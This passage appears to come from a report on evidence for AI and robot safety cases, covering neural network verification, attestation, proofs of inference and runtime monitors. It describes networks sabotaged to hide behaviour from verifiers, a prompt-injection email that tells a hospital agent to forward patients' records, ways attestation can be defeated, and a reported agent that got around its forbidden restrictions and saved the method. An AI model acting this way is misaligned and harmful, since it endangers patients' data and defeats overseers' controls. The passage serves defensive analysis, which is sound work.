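Most of these tools model arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

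*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that rounding breaks. Some networks use the SoftSign function, *x*/(1 + |*x*|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never produces a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. Whether such a small drop matters depends on the rest of the network.

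Rounding can also undermine claims about a whole network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) systematically found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about a network that others had already trained.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. One recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when the same processor and software library handled ten at a time. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on four such networks. For two of the networks, no set-up reliably detected the hidden behaviour.

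These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the experiment does not show that ordinary networks fail this way. The result matters most to a buyer who does not fully trust the supplier. It also shows that a proof about the planner may no longer apply if the manufacturer moves the planner to a different processor, even if its parameters stay the same.

Szász and colleagues point to a partial solution for computers that always perform the operations in one known order, with known precision and rounding. A tool can follow the same steps and produce bounds that hold for the real computation, but many computers that run neural networks are less predictable. An engineer can also prove a stricter limit than the robot needs, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5 for the turn, which leaves room for ordinary rounding errors but offers little protection against sabotage.

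Checking the program code directly would avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, but general-purpose software verifiers are not yet good at it. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11%, the wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time.

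### What a proof about images leaves out

An engineer can write down the region for an ACAS Xu property because each input has a meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. A camera image is a long list of brightness values, and no formula specifies which lists show a pedestrian. A network can be verified only against a requirement, and Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* identifies the underlying difficulty as machine learning's reliance on training data instead of explicit requirements.

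Researchers usually prove something else, called robustness. They take a known image *c* and a small distance ε, and show that the network gives every image within that distance the same label:

‖*x* − *c*‖ ≤ ε implies label(*x*) = label(*c*).

The number of images a robustness proof covers can be misleading, because they all look the same to a person. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If each can go up or down by one step or stay the same, there are up to 3^3,072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. Suppose the planner's camera network mistakes a child sitting on the floor for a box. A robustness proof might still succeed, but it would show that the network makes the same mistake on every one of those images. It would not cover a photograph of the child taken from the other side of the corridor.

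Some researchers choose regions that correspond more closely to physical changes. MetaRoom, one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples for six. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the hospital robot covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second at full speed. The region also lets each pixel vary independently between its darkest and brightest values during the movement, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera movement would produce.

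Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates images. In the competition's cGAN cases, one network generates an image of a road scene from five numbers, the first being the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network estimates that distance from the image. The tools try to prove that, for all inputs in a small range, the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. This is much closer to a requirement an engineer might write for a real car. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12. But the proofs apply to generated images, and someone still has to show by experiment that those images resemble a real camera's.

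Proofs about networks that process language have the same problem. In the SafeNLP cases, a language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each proof must cover a box around the numbers for several versions of a sentence with the same meaning. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples for the other 662. Nobody checks whether the points inside each box correspond to real sentences, and the proofs don't cover the language model.

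A robustness proof is therefore useful evidence that small disturbances, such as camera noise, will not change an answer, but it is not evidence that the answer was right. The manufacturer would still need tests with many different people in realistic positions, or a safeguard outside the network, to support the claim that the robot gives way to people.

### Checking a model of a whole robot

Proofs can also cover how the parts of a robot work together. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, study an illustrative robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A supervising controller called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It has three modes:

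- Patrol: the robot moves at full speed.
- Caution: the robot slows down after a warning-level radiation reading.
- Emergency Retrieval: the robot stops after a critical reading and waits for someone to recover it.

The researchers described the controllers in RoboChart, a language for modelling robot software as states and the transitions between them. A tool called FDR4 then examined every state the model could reach. The safety wrapper had 209 such states, and FDR4 confirmed that the wrapper never gets stuck and always responds in the same way to the same events. Other requirements written for FDR4 are that each radiation reading leads to the correct speed command and that the wrapper ignores operators' requests outside Patrol mode.

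FDR4 cannot calculate how likely a mission is to succeed, so the researchers built a second model in PRISM, which can. In it, each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. Each reading after a successful move has an 8% chance of being at warning level and a 2% chance of being critical. PRISM can then calculate, for example, the probability of finishing the patrol or the expected time in Caution mode.

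Even if PRISM's arithmetic is correct, such results are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. With a 1% chance of an error per move, a robot that makes all four moves has a probability of 0.99^4, or about 96%, of avoiding the forbidden zones. If the true chance of an error is 2% per move, that probability falls to about 92%.

One PRISM property also differs from its description. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, but the formula requires that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in Caution mode while radiation is at warning level. A mission would pass if the wrapper ignored the first warning and responded to the second, and would fail if there were no warnings, even though the wrapper had done nothing wrong. The formula should have required every warning received in Patrol mode to lead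 to Caution mode, unless a critical reading comes first.

The study's main practical contribution is a program called PRISM2GSN, which keeps the assurance case up to date. When an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, it does the following:

1. It runs PRISM on the model and reads the results.
2. It creates a top goal stating that the robot satisfies the set of properties.
3. Beneath that, it creates one goal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution.

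This prevents the common problem of engineers rerunning an analysis but forgetting to update the safety case. The program does not check whether a formula means what its author intended, so the mistake about Caution mode could pass into the new case. As described, it also watches only the file of properties, so an engineer who changed only the model would have to remember to trigger an update. People still have to link the RoboChart results by hand and add the labels that connect goals to monitoring during operation.

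The study covers models, not software running on a physical robot, and the researchers leave learned components to future work. A complete safety case would have to cover that software and the learned components, and justify the wrapper's design. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)* warns that stopping immediately can itself be dangerous, and that verified components can form an unsafe system if their assumptions conflict. For this robot, the safety case would need evidence that stopping where radiation is critical is better than driving away.

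### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend proof from a robot's software to its effects on the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

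For the hospital robot, the world model would cover the wheels, the floor and the ways people move. The specification might require the chance of hitting someone at more than walking pace to be below one in a million per day. A proof that the robot meets this requirement would be far more useful than a proof that the planner's outputs are stable near known images.

The main objection to proofs about models of autonomous systems is that nobody has an accurate mathematical model of a busy hospital corridor, where a patient on crutches may stumble or a visitor may step backwards while talking. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that even for conventional systems, stating what designers assume about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the work.

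Perception causes a second difficulty. A world model can predict what will happen next only if the robot knows where people are now, which it learns from its sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for many systems, including self-driving cars, it is hard to build even an independent safeguard that perceives its surroundings without machine learning. They treat perception separately from the problem of acting safely. Once a system has a trustworthy picture of the world, engineers can use established calculations to keep its actions within safe limits, but proof does not solve the problem of obtaining that picture.

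Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can include probabilities or a range of possible outcomes, provided that reality falls within them. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when the two differ. They acknowledge that any guarantee is relative to the model.

These replies are reasonable, but a cautious model makes safety harder to prove, much as loose bounds did in the two-neuron example. If the model allows someone to step out of any doorway without warning, the verifier cannot prove that a robot passing close by at 1 metre per second will avoid them. The robot would have to slow down at every door. That may be the right decision in a hospital, and under the proposal the manufacturer at least has to make it openly. In a more crowded or less predictable place, a model cautious enough to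 be true might leave the robot unable to do its job.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA funds related work through a programme that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning. It supported Bloomfield and Rushby's report and some of the research behind the 2026 competition.

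The results of that competition indicate how large a world model today's tools can handle. In one set of problems, cersyve, the task is to determine whether a safety condition holds throughout a control system's range of operation. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, but the systems have only two to six variables. A model of a corridor with ten people would need at least 40, even if it recorded only each person's position and velocity on the floor. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 cases and found counterexamples for the rest, but the model of the drone's physics in those proofs is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the actual physics.

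## Cryptographic evidence about what ran

A proof or test record for the hospital robot's planner is useful only if the robot runs the planner that the engineers examined. The robot's safety case addresses this in claim (b), that the robot runs only the approved version of the model. The manufacturer could support the claim with a digital signature, attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Signatures

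To sign a model file, the manufacturer computes the file's fingerprint and combines it with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A tiny version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works like this:

1. The manufacturer chooses two secret prime numbers, 3 and 17, and publishes their product, 51, together with the number 5.
2. From the primes it works out a private number, 13. This number works because 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 32.
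3. Suppose the file's fingerprint is 2. The signature is the remainder when 2^13 is divided by 51, which is 32.
4. The hospital computes 32^5, divides by 51 and gets a remainder of 2. This matches the fingerprint of the file it received, so it accepts the signature.

Anyone who can split 51 into 3 × 17 can work out the private number and sign whatever they like. Real keys use products with hundreds of digits, which are far harder to split. If the check succeeds, a reviewer is entitled to believe this:

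> Someone able to use the manufacturer's private key signed this exact file, unless an attacker can break the signature scheme or the fingerprint method.

A valid signature does not show that the robot has loaded the file, or that the manufacturer still approves of it. If the manufacturer withdraws version 6 of the planner because of a fault, its signature remains valid, and a start-up program that accepts any signed file will accept it. Claim (b) therefore still depends on the start-up check against the approved list, and someone has to keep that list up to date.

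Signatures on logs have similar limits. If a signed entry records that the robot gave way, the signature shows that the robot's key signed it, but the robot may have misclassified what happened. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Someone could still cut entries off the end undetected unless the hospital keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

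### Attestation

If someone has replaced the robot's software, the new software can skip the signature check and report that everything is in order. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software and data it has loaded, is meant to prevent this. On the robot it could work as follows:

1. The maker of a security chip puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
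2. When the robot starts, a small fixed program records the next program's fingerprint in the chip before running it. Each program does the same for whatever it loads, including the planner's model file.
3. The chip combines the fingerprints into one value, the measurement, which software cannot reset without restarting the robot.
4. The hospital's server sends a random number that it has never used before.
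5. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together.
6. The server checks the chip's signature, the certificate and the random number. It then looks for the measurement on its approved list.

Without the random number, an attacker could swap the model and send the server a report from the day before. A successful check supports this statement:

> A chip certified by this maker signed this measurement after the hospital sent this random number. The measurement is accurate if the start-up program and the chip work correctly and nobody else has the chip's key.

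That statement does not fully establish claim (b). If the planner downloads its model after the last measurement, someone can change the model without changing the report. An attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software could also alter the model in memory while the robot is running. A tampered robot might pass the server's question to an untampered one and return the other robot's answer, so the hospital must know which chip is in which robot.

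AI companies use attestation in data centres to reassure customers who do not control the computers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which an Intel processor attests to the software it has loaded and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) produces its own report. The GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after the attestation passes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that an auditor can then compare the measured code with fingerprints of published source code. The auditor cannot learn what the software does from the measurement alone.

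Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the aim as making users' trust "cryptographically guaranteed". That is a little too strong, because the cryptography only establishes which key signed the attestation report. The report's accuracy depends on the hardware, where researchers have found weaknesses.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 GPUs encrypt data travelling to and from the main processor, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. To exploit this, an attacker would have to read the memory or tap the links, which would normally require physical access to the machine. Nvidia added encryption for both in its next generation of GPUs.

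An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can do more damage, because they can sign a report containing any measurement and it will pass every step of the server's check. TEE.fail (2025) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The attack required physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. A hospital robot left overnight in corridors and storerooms is easier to reach than a server in a locked data centre, so the safety case should state who could open the robot and how staff would notice.

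Attested hardware also does not protect data that leaks by another route. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs models only on attested hardware. A prompt can leak before it reaches the protected machine or through a flaw in approved software, so this does not show that anyone defeated the hardware.

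Even so, attestation can improve on a bare promise. Many providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they will not keep customers' prompts. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that customers have no evidence that the software enforces this policy. A proof that a particular program never stores prompts, combined with attestation that the provider is running that program, would give them some evidence. Customers would need both, because the proof might be about software the provider does not use, and the attested software might store every prompt.

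### Proofs that a program produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program turns a given input into a given output without revealing the secret data that the program used. For a neural network, the secret data would usually be the weights, which make up most of its parameters. Such a proof typically involves these steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
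2. The provider runs the model and records the intermediate values.
3. Software turns the program into equations that hold only if every recorded step is correct.
4. The provider commits to the recorded values, so it cannot change them later.
5. Both sides derive random-looking challenges from the commitments, and the provider answers them.
6. The verifier checks the answers without needing the weights.

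Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives simple rules for writing a requirement as an equation. The statement *x* = *y* becomes (*x* − *y*)², which is 0 only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose that the model's fingerprint *m* must be one of two approved values, *A* or *B*, and that the speed *s* sent to the limiter must equal the planner's request *r*. The requirement becomes

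(*m* − *A*)² × (*m* − *B*)² + (*s* − *r*)² = 0.

Neither part of the sum can be negative, so the total is 0 only if both parts are 0.

A model involves too many equations to check one at a time, so proof systems combine them into polynomials and test those at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is 1,000 and the random point is chosen from 2^124 values, the probability that a single test misses a false polynomial is at most 1,000/2^124, or about 5 in 10^35.

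*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models that uses challenges from a set of about that size. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for the whole proof, which grows with the number of attempts. If the hash function behaves like an ideal random one, an attacker who made 2^60 attempts would succeed with a probability of at most 2^−43, about one in nine trillion.

But the equations can be wrong. Sable does arithmetic modulo 2,130,706,433, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that number. The values 500 and 2,130,706,933 are therefore identical in the equations, much as an oversized speed request wrapped round in the 16-bit version of the robot's limiter. A provider could exploit this to prove a false result. Solberg prevents this by limiting the size of every intermediate value.

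When a proof passes, the reviewer may believe the following:

> For some weights that match this commitment, this exact program turns this input into this output, unless someone can break the proof system.

This statement covers only a calculation, so separate evidence is needed that the robot acted on the output and that the input was what its scanner detected. Solberg also warns that the verifier must not get the commitment from the provider, who could supply one for a different model. Similarly, customers of a language model must know the whole input. If a provider secretly adds instructions before the customer's question, the proof applies to the longer text and not to the question the customer asked.

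Proof systems differ in what they count as "this exact program." FlashProve, a system Anthropic released in November 2026, does not check where a reply ends, so according to Solberg, a reply cut short still passes. Sable's equations include the stopping rule, so a shortened reply fails.

### What attestation and proofs of inference cost

Running a trained model is called inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) justifies proving inference on the grounds that users cannot otherwise tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the inference itself, and much more than attestation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took over six minutes to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter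 model. Anthropic's FlashProve can handle a much larger model, but Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

| Method | Model | Parameters | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds to prove one inference, 2.4 seconds to check | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
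| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 19 seconds to check | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 70 to 95 times overhead | Solberg; Pogorelec |
| Attested hardware, four Nvidia B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | About 1.5% less output per second | Asad and Grunseid |

Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens (words or parts of words) and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof for that request takes up 135 megabytes. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a provider who used them with a secret model would reveal all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and take up about 19 megabytes. FlashProve's designers proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, but they tested the program that implements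 it without proving the program correct.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values but opens only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But checking one path covers much less of the calculation than a zkLLM proof does.

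Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, but their method is careful. They ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3% of its output, a badly configured one lost 30 to 40%, and training lost 10 to 13%. They did not time attestation or test whether the protection works.

Another drawback of proofs of inference is that they can require changing the model. Rounding differs between computers, so an ordinary model has no single correct output to prove. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within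 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The whole-number version is still a different deployment, so tests of the original may not apply to it.

The robot's planner is far smaller than these language models, but it must choose a speed many times a second, so attestation at start-up suits claim (b) better than a proof of every choice. After a collision, however, an investigator could ask for a proof covering the last few seconds, if the planner uses exact arithmetic and the robot has kept the planner's inputs.

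### Running the approved version and being safe

Suppose version 7 of the planner mistakes a child sitting on the floor for a box. Version 7 is on the approved list, the manufacturer's signature is valid, and the chip reports the right measurement every morning. These checks would give the same results if version 7 recognised every child. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a pass therefore has a weight of 0 as evidence for the claim that the robot gives way to people.

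The checks help show which other evidence is relevant. If the 2,000 recorded encounters with people come from version 7, attestation gives the hospital a reason to apply those records to the robot in its corridor, because it addresses the undercutting defeater that the robot may be running something else.

*Toward High-Assurance AI* (2026) proposes an "assurance claim ladder" to keep such claims apart. It separates claims about execution, about bounded properties and about safety in the real world. For the robot, they might be:

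- Execution: the planner with this fingerprint turned this scanner reading into a request for 0.8 metres per second.
- Bounded property: for every scanner reading with an object less than half a metre ahead, the planner requests 0.2 metres per second or less.
- Real-world safety: the robot does not injure people in this hospital.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the execution claim for one reading. The bounded property covers every reading in a region, so it needs a proof about the network itself. The claim about injuries also depends on the scanner, the brakes and how people behave. *Toward High-Assurance AI* treats cryptographic proof, attestation and formal specifications as layers of evidence for a safety case, and concludes that none is yet ready for use with the most advanced AI systems.

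Gabbay proposes using cryptography to check whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written policy, in addition to checking execution. The agent would attach a certificate to each important action proving that it meets the policy, whereas a signature shows only where a request came from. The receiving system would reject any action without a valid certificate. The agent could be a black box. Gabbay has worked out the logic but has not yet built a full system.

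The certificate proves only that the run satisfied the rule as encoded. In the equation above, if the manufacturer sets *B* to the fingerprint of the faulty version 7, the robot can produce a valid certificate while running version 7. If a bug in the compiler drops the term (*s* − *r*)², the certificate is valid whatever speed reaches the limiter. Gabbay states both limits and adds that a certificate cannot show that people chose the proof system's settings properly. A reviewer therefore has to read the policy and ask how the developers checked the compiler.

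A missing or invalid certificate does not prove a violation either. Gabbay gives the example of a table that correctly records 2² = 4 but fails the check because it leaves out the steps leading to that result. Similarly, a robot whose certificate fails may still have chosen a safe speed.

### When hard problems get easier

Most of these guarantees depend on a calculation that nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. For RSA, an attacker who can factor the public number can forge signatures. Many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast way to factor such numbers, but no one has proved that it's impossible. Late in 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several kinds of cryptography.

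In early November, according to the news site Digg, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. Its AI agents found the weaknesses within weeks, with guidance from human experts. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring the public numbers of many keys in bulk. Cryptographers already considered 1024-bit keys outdated, but a hospital machine built in 2006 could easily have used them and still be in service.

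At the end of the month Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on such problems. An internal Claude model had found a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", between polynomial and exponential. As an illustration, for a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^1,024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100, but these figures are not the running time of Claude's algorithm.

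In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster and cryptographers to revisit existing projections in view of what AI can now do.

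In a separate warning the day before, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the government had still not named the affected schemes by 7 December.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from advice the National Security Agency (NSA) published at the same time that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic curves, like RSA, are a common basis for signatures. The NSA told operators to record which algorithms each system uses, and to look in particular for those on a list that includes most elliptic curves but not RSA. Valsorda's reading of the advice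 is careful, but no official source has confirmed it.

If Valsorda is right, some kinds of evidence about AI systems are more at risk than others. Intel has used P-256 to sign its attestation reports, so an attacker might be able to forge a report without touching the hardware. The NSA's list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which zkLLM uses. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions, which are also used to make fingerprints and are not on the part of the list that Valsorda quotes. Two proofs of the same statement can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to stay secure, and a reviewer who knows only that a developer has a "cryptographic proof" cannot tell which kind it is.

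### A plan for a twenty-year life

A hospital might keep its robots for twenty years, and nobody can predict which schemes will still be secure by then. The safety case can at least record each scheme, the assumption behind it and what the manufacturer will do if the assumption fails. For the robot, the record might begin like this:

| Evidence | Scheme | Assumption | Replacement plan |
|---|---|---|---|
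| Signature on the list of approved models | P-256 | Nobody can work out the private key from the public key | Sign with ML-DSA, then make every robot reject P-256 |
| Fingerprints of model files | SHA-256 | Nobody can make two files with the same fingerprint | Recompute all fingerprints with a new method |
| Attestation report | P-256, fixed in the chip | Nobody can work out or extract the chip's key | Replace the chip, and have technicians inspect each robot until then |

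The manufacturer needs to check that each plan is possible before it sells the robot. If the start-up program and its public key are in memory that no one can rewrite, changing the signature scheme means changing the hardware. A small chip may also not have room for an ML-DSA signature, which takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256.

Valsorda points out that a system that adds a new signature scheme becomes secure only once it stops trusting every vulnerable key. A robot that accepts either ML-DSA or P-256 is no safer than one that accepts P-256 alone, because an attacker can forge the P-256 signature. Until ML-DSA is practical, the NSA's advice allows 3072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384.

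Once someone can forge P-256 signatures, they can create a log in 2036, date it 2026, and give it a signature that looks as valid as the one on a genuine 2026 log. To keep the two distinguishable, the hospital can have an independent body add a dated signature to its old logs, using a stronger scheme, while P-256 is still secure. A signature added after P-256 is broken would show only that the log existed when that signature was added.

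## Runtime gates, monitors and fallback controllers

Even if a hospital knows exactly which planner its robot is running, it has no guarantee of how that planner will behave. The manufacturer can make the hospital less dependent on the planner by adding parts that check or overrule it during operation. These include gates, which can refuse an action, and monitors, which watch the system and raise an alarm or trigger a fallback, often a simpler controller that takes over.

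### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The danger was that one of them would write a program to read other people's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a defence called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

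- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt goes through it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

The robot's speed limiter is one line of code, so it easily meets the condition on size. To prevent tampering, the manufacturer could put the limiter on its own processor, with memory that the planner cannot change. The robot's case already includes an inspection of other routes to the motors, which is evidence that every command goes through the limiter.

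Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that failed the test. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and the operating system mostly ran with that protection switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the reference monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely.

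### When a simpler controller should take over

A gate can deny access to a file without doing anything else, but a moving machine always has to do something next. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a small piece of decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

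The decision logic has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident, whatever the complex one does before the next check. Suppose the robot's simple controller just applies the brakes when the scanner reports an object within half a metre. The engineer has these figures:

- The robot's top speed, *v*, is 1 metre per second.
- The delay, *t*, is up to 0.2 seconds, including the wait for the next scan and the time the brakes take to respond.
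- The brakes slow the robot by *a* = 1.25 metres per second every second.
- The scanner's error, *e*, is up to 0.05 metres.

To stop before reaching a stationary object, the robot needs to start the process at a reported distance of

*e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65 metres.

Half a metre is therefore too short. If the scanner reports 0.5 metres when the true distance is 0.45, the robot travels 0.2 metres before the brakes act. It then has 0.25 metres left but needs 0.4 to stop, so it hits the object at about 0.6 metres per second.

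The switching distance also has to allow for people moving. The robot takes *t* + *v*/*a* = 1 second to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, which raises the switching distance to 2.15 metres. If the limiter holds the robot to 0.5 metres per second in busy corridors, the distance falls to 1.15 metres.

Each of these numbers is an assumption that the safety case has to support. On a wet floor where the brakes slow the robot at only 0.8 m/s², it would need 3.05 metres at full speed instead of 2.15.

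Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, which originally covered drones when it came out in 2017. A 2021 revision covers aircraft more generally and calls the approach "run-time assurance". It describes how developers can use a function too complex to certify by ordinary means, provided that dependable monitors and recovery functions keep the aircraft within safe bounds.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force credits it with saving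 several other pilots.

These rescues are strong evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed. They do not give a failure rate, which would also require a count of the occasions when the system should have acted and did not. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the designers also had to avoid unnecessary interventions. They ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding collisions.

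### Gates for language-model agents

Suppose the hospital also uses a language-model agent that reads staff email and books the robot's deliveries. A pharmacist asks it to send the robot to the ward that Priya named in her last email. If an attacker has added a line to that email telling the agent to forward patients' records, the agent may forward them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the pharmacist's instructions and the contents of the email as one stream of text.

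An instruction to an agent not to do something is only a runtime promise. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a report of an agent that discovered an interface through which it could get around the restrictions on its task. Its instructions expressly forbade this, but the agent did it anyway and saved the method for later.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker recommends running an agent in an isolated environment whose only exit is a gateway that checks every tool call against a written policy. Brooker works on a product of this kind at Amazon Web Services. If the policy allows only one refund per order, and none larger than the purchase price, a shop can work out the most it could lose, whatever an attacker writes to the agent. However, the sample policy in the post checks only who is making the request and whether the amount is below 500, so by itself it would allow two refunds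 of 499 on a purchase of 20.

A policy on individual actions may also miss an attack that uses a permitted action for the wrong purpose. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. For the pharmacist's request, it would work roughly like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the pharmacist's request, but not the email, and writes a short program.
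2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs information from the email, a "quarantined" model extracts it. This model cannot use any tools.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values involved against a policy.

The program might be:

```
email = get_last_email("Priya")
ward = ask_quarantined_model("Which ward?", email)
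send_robot(ward)
```

Text in the email cannot add a fourth line that forwards patients' records, because the privileged model never receives that text. But the text could make the quarantined model return "loading bay" as the ward. The interpreter records that `ward` came from an email, so the policy can require that the value match a list of wards or that the pharmacist confirm it.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomes the design, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for two separate models. Willison's main worry is that people have to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many confirmation requests will start approving everything.

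### What CaMeL costs

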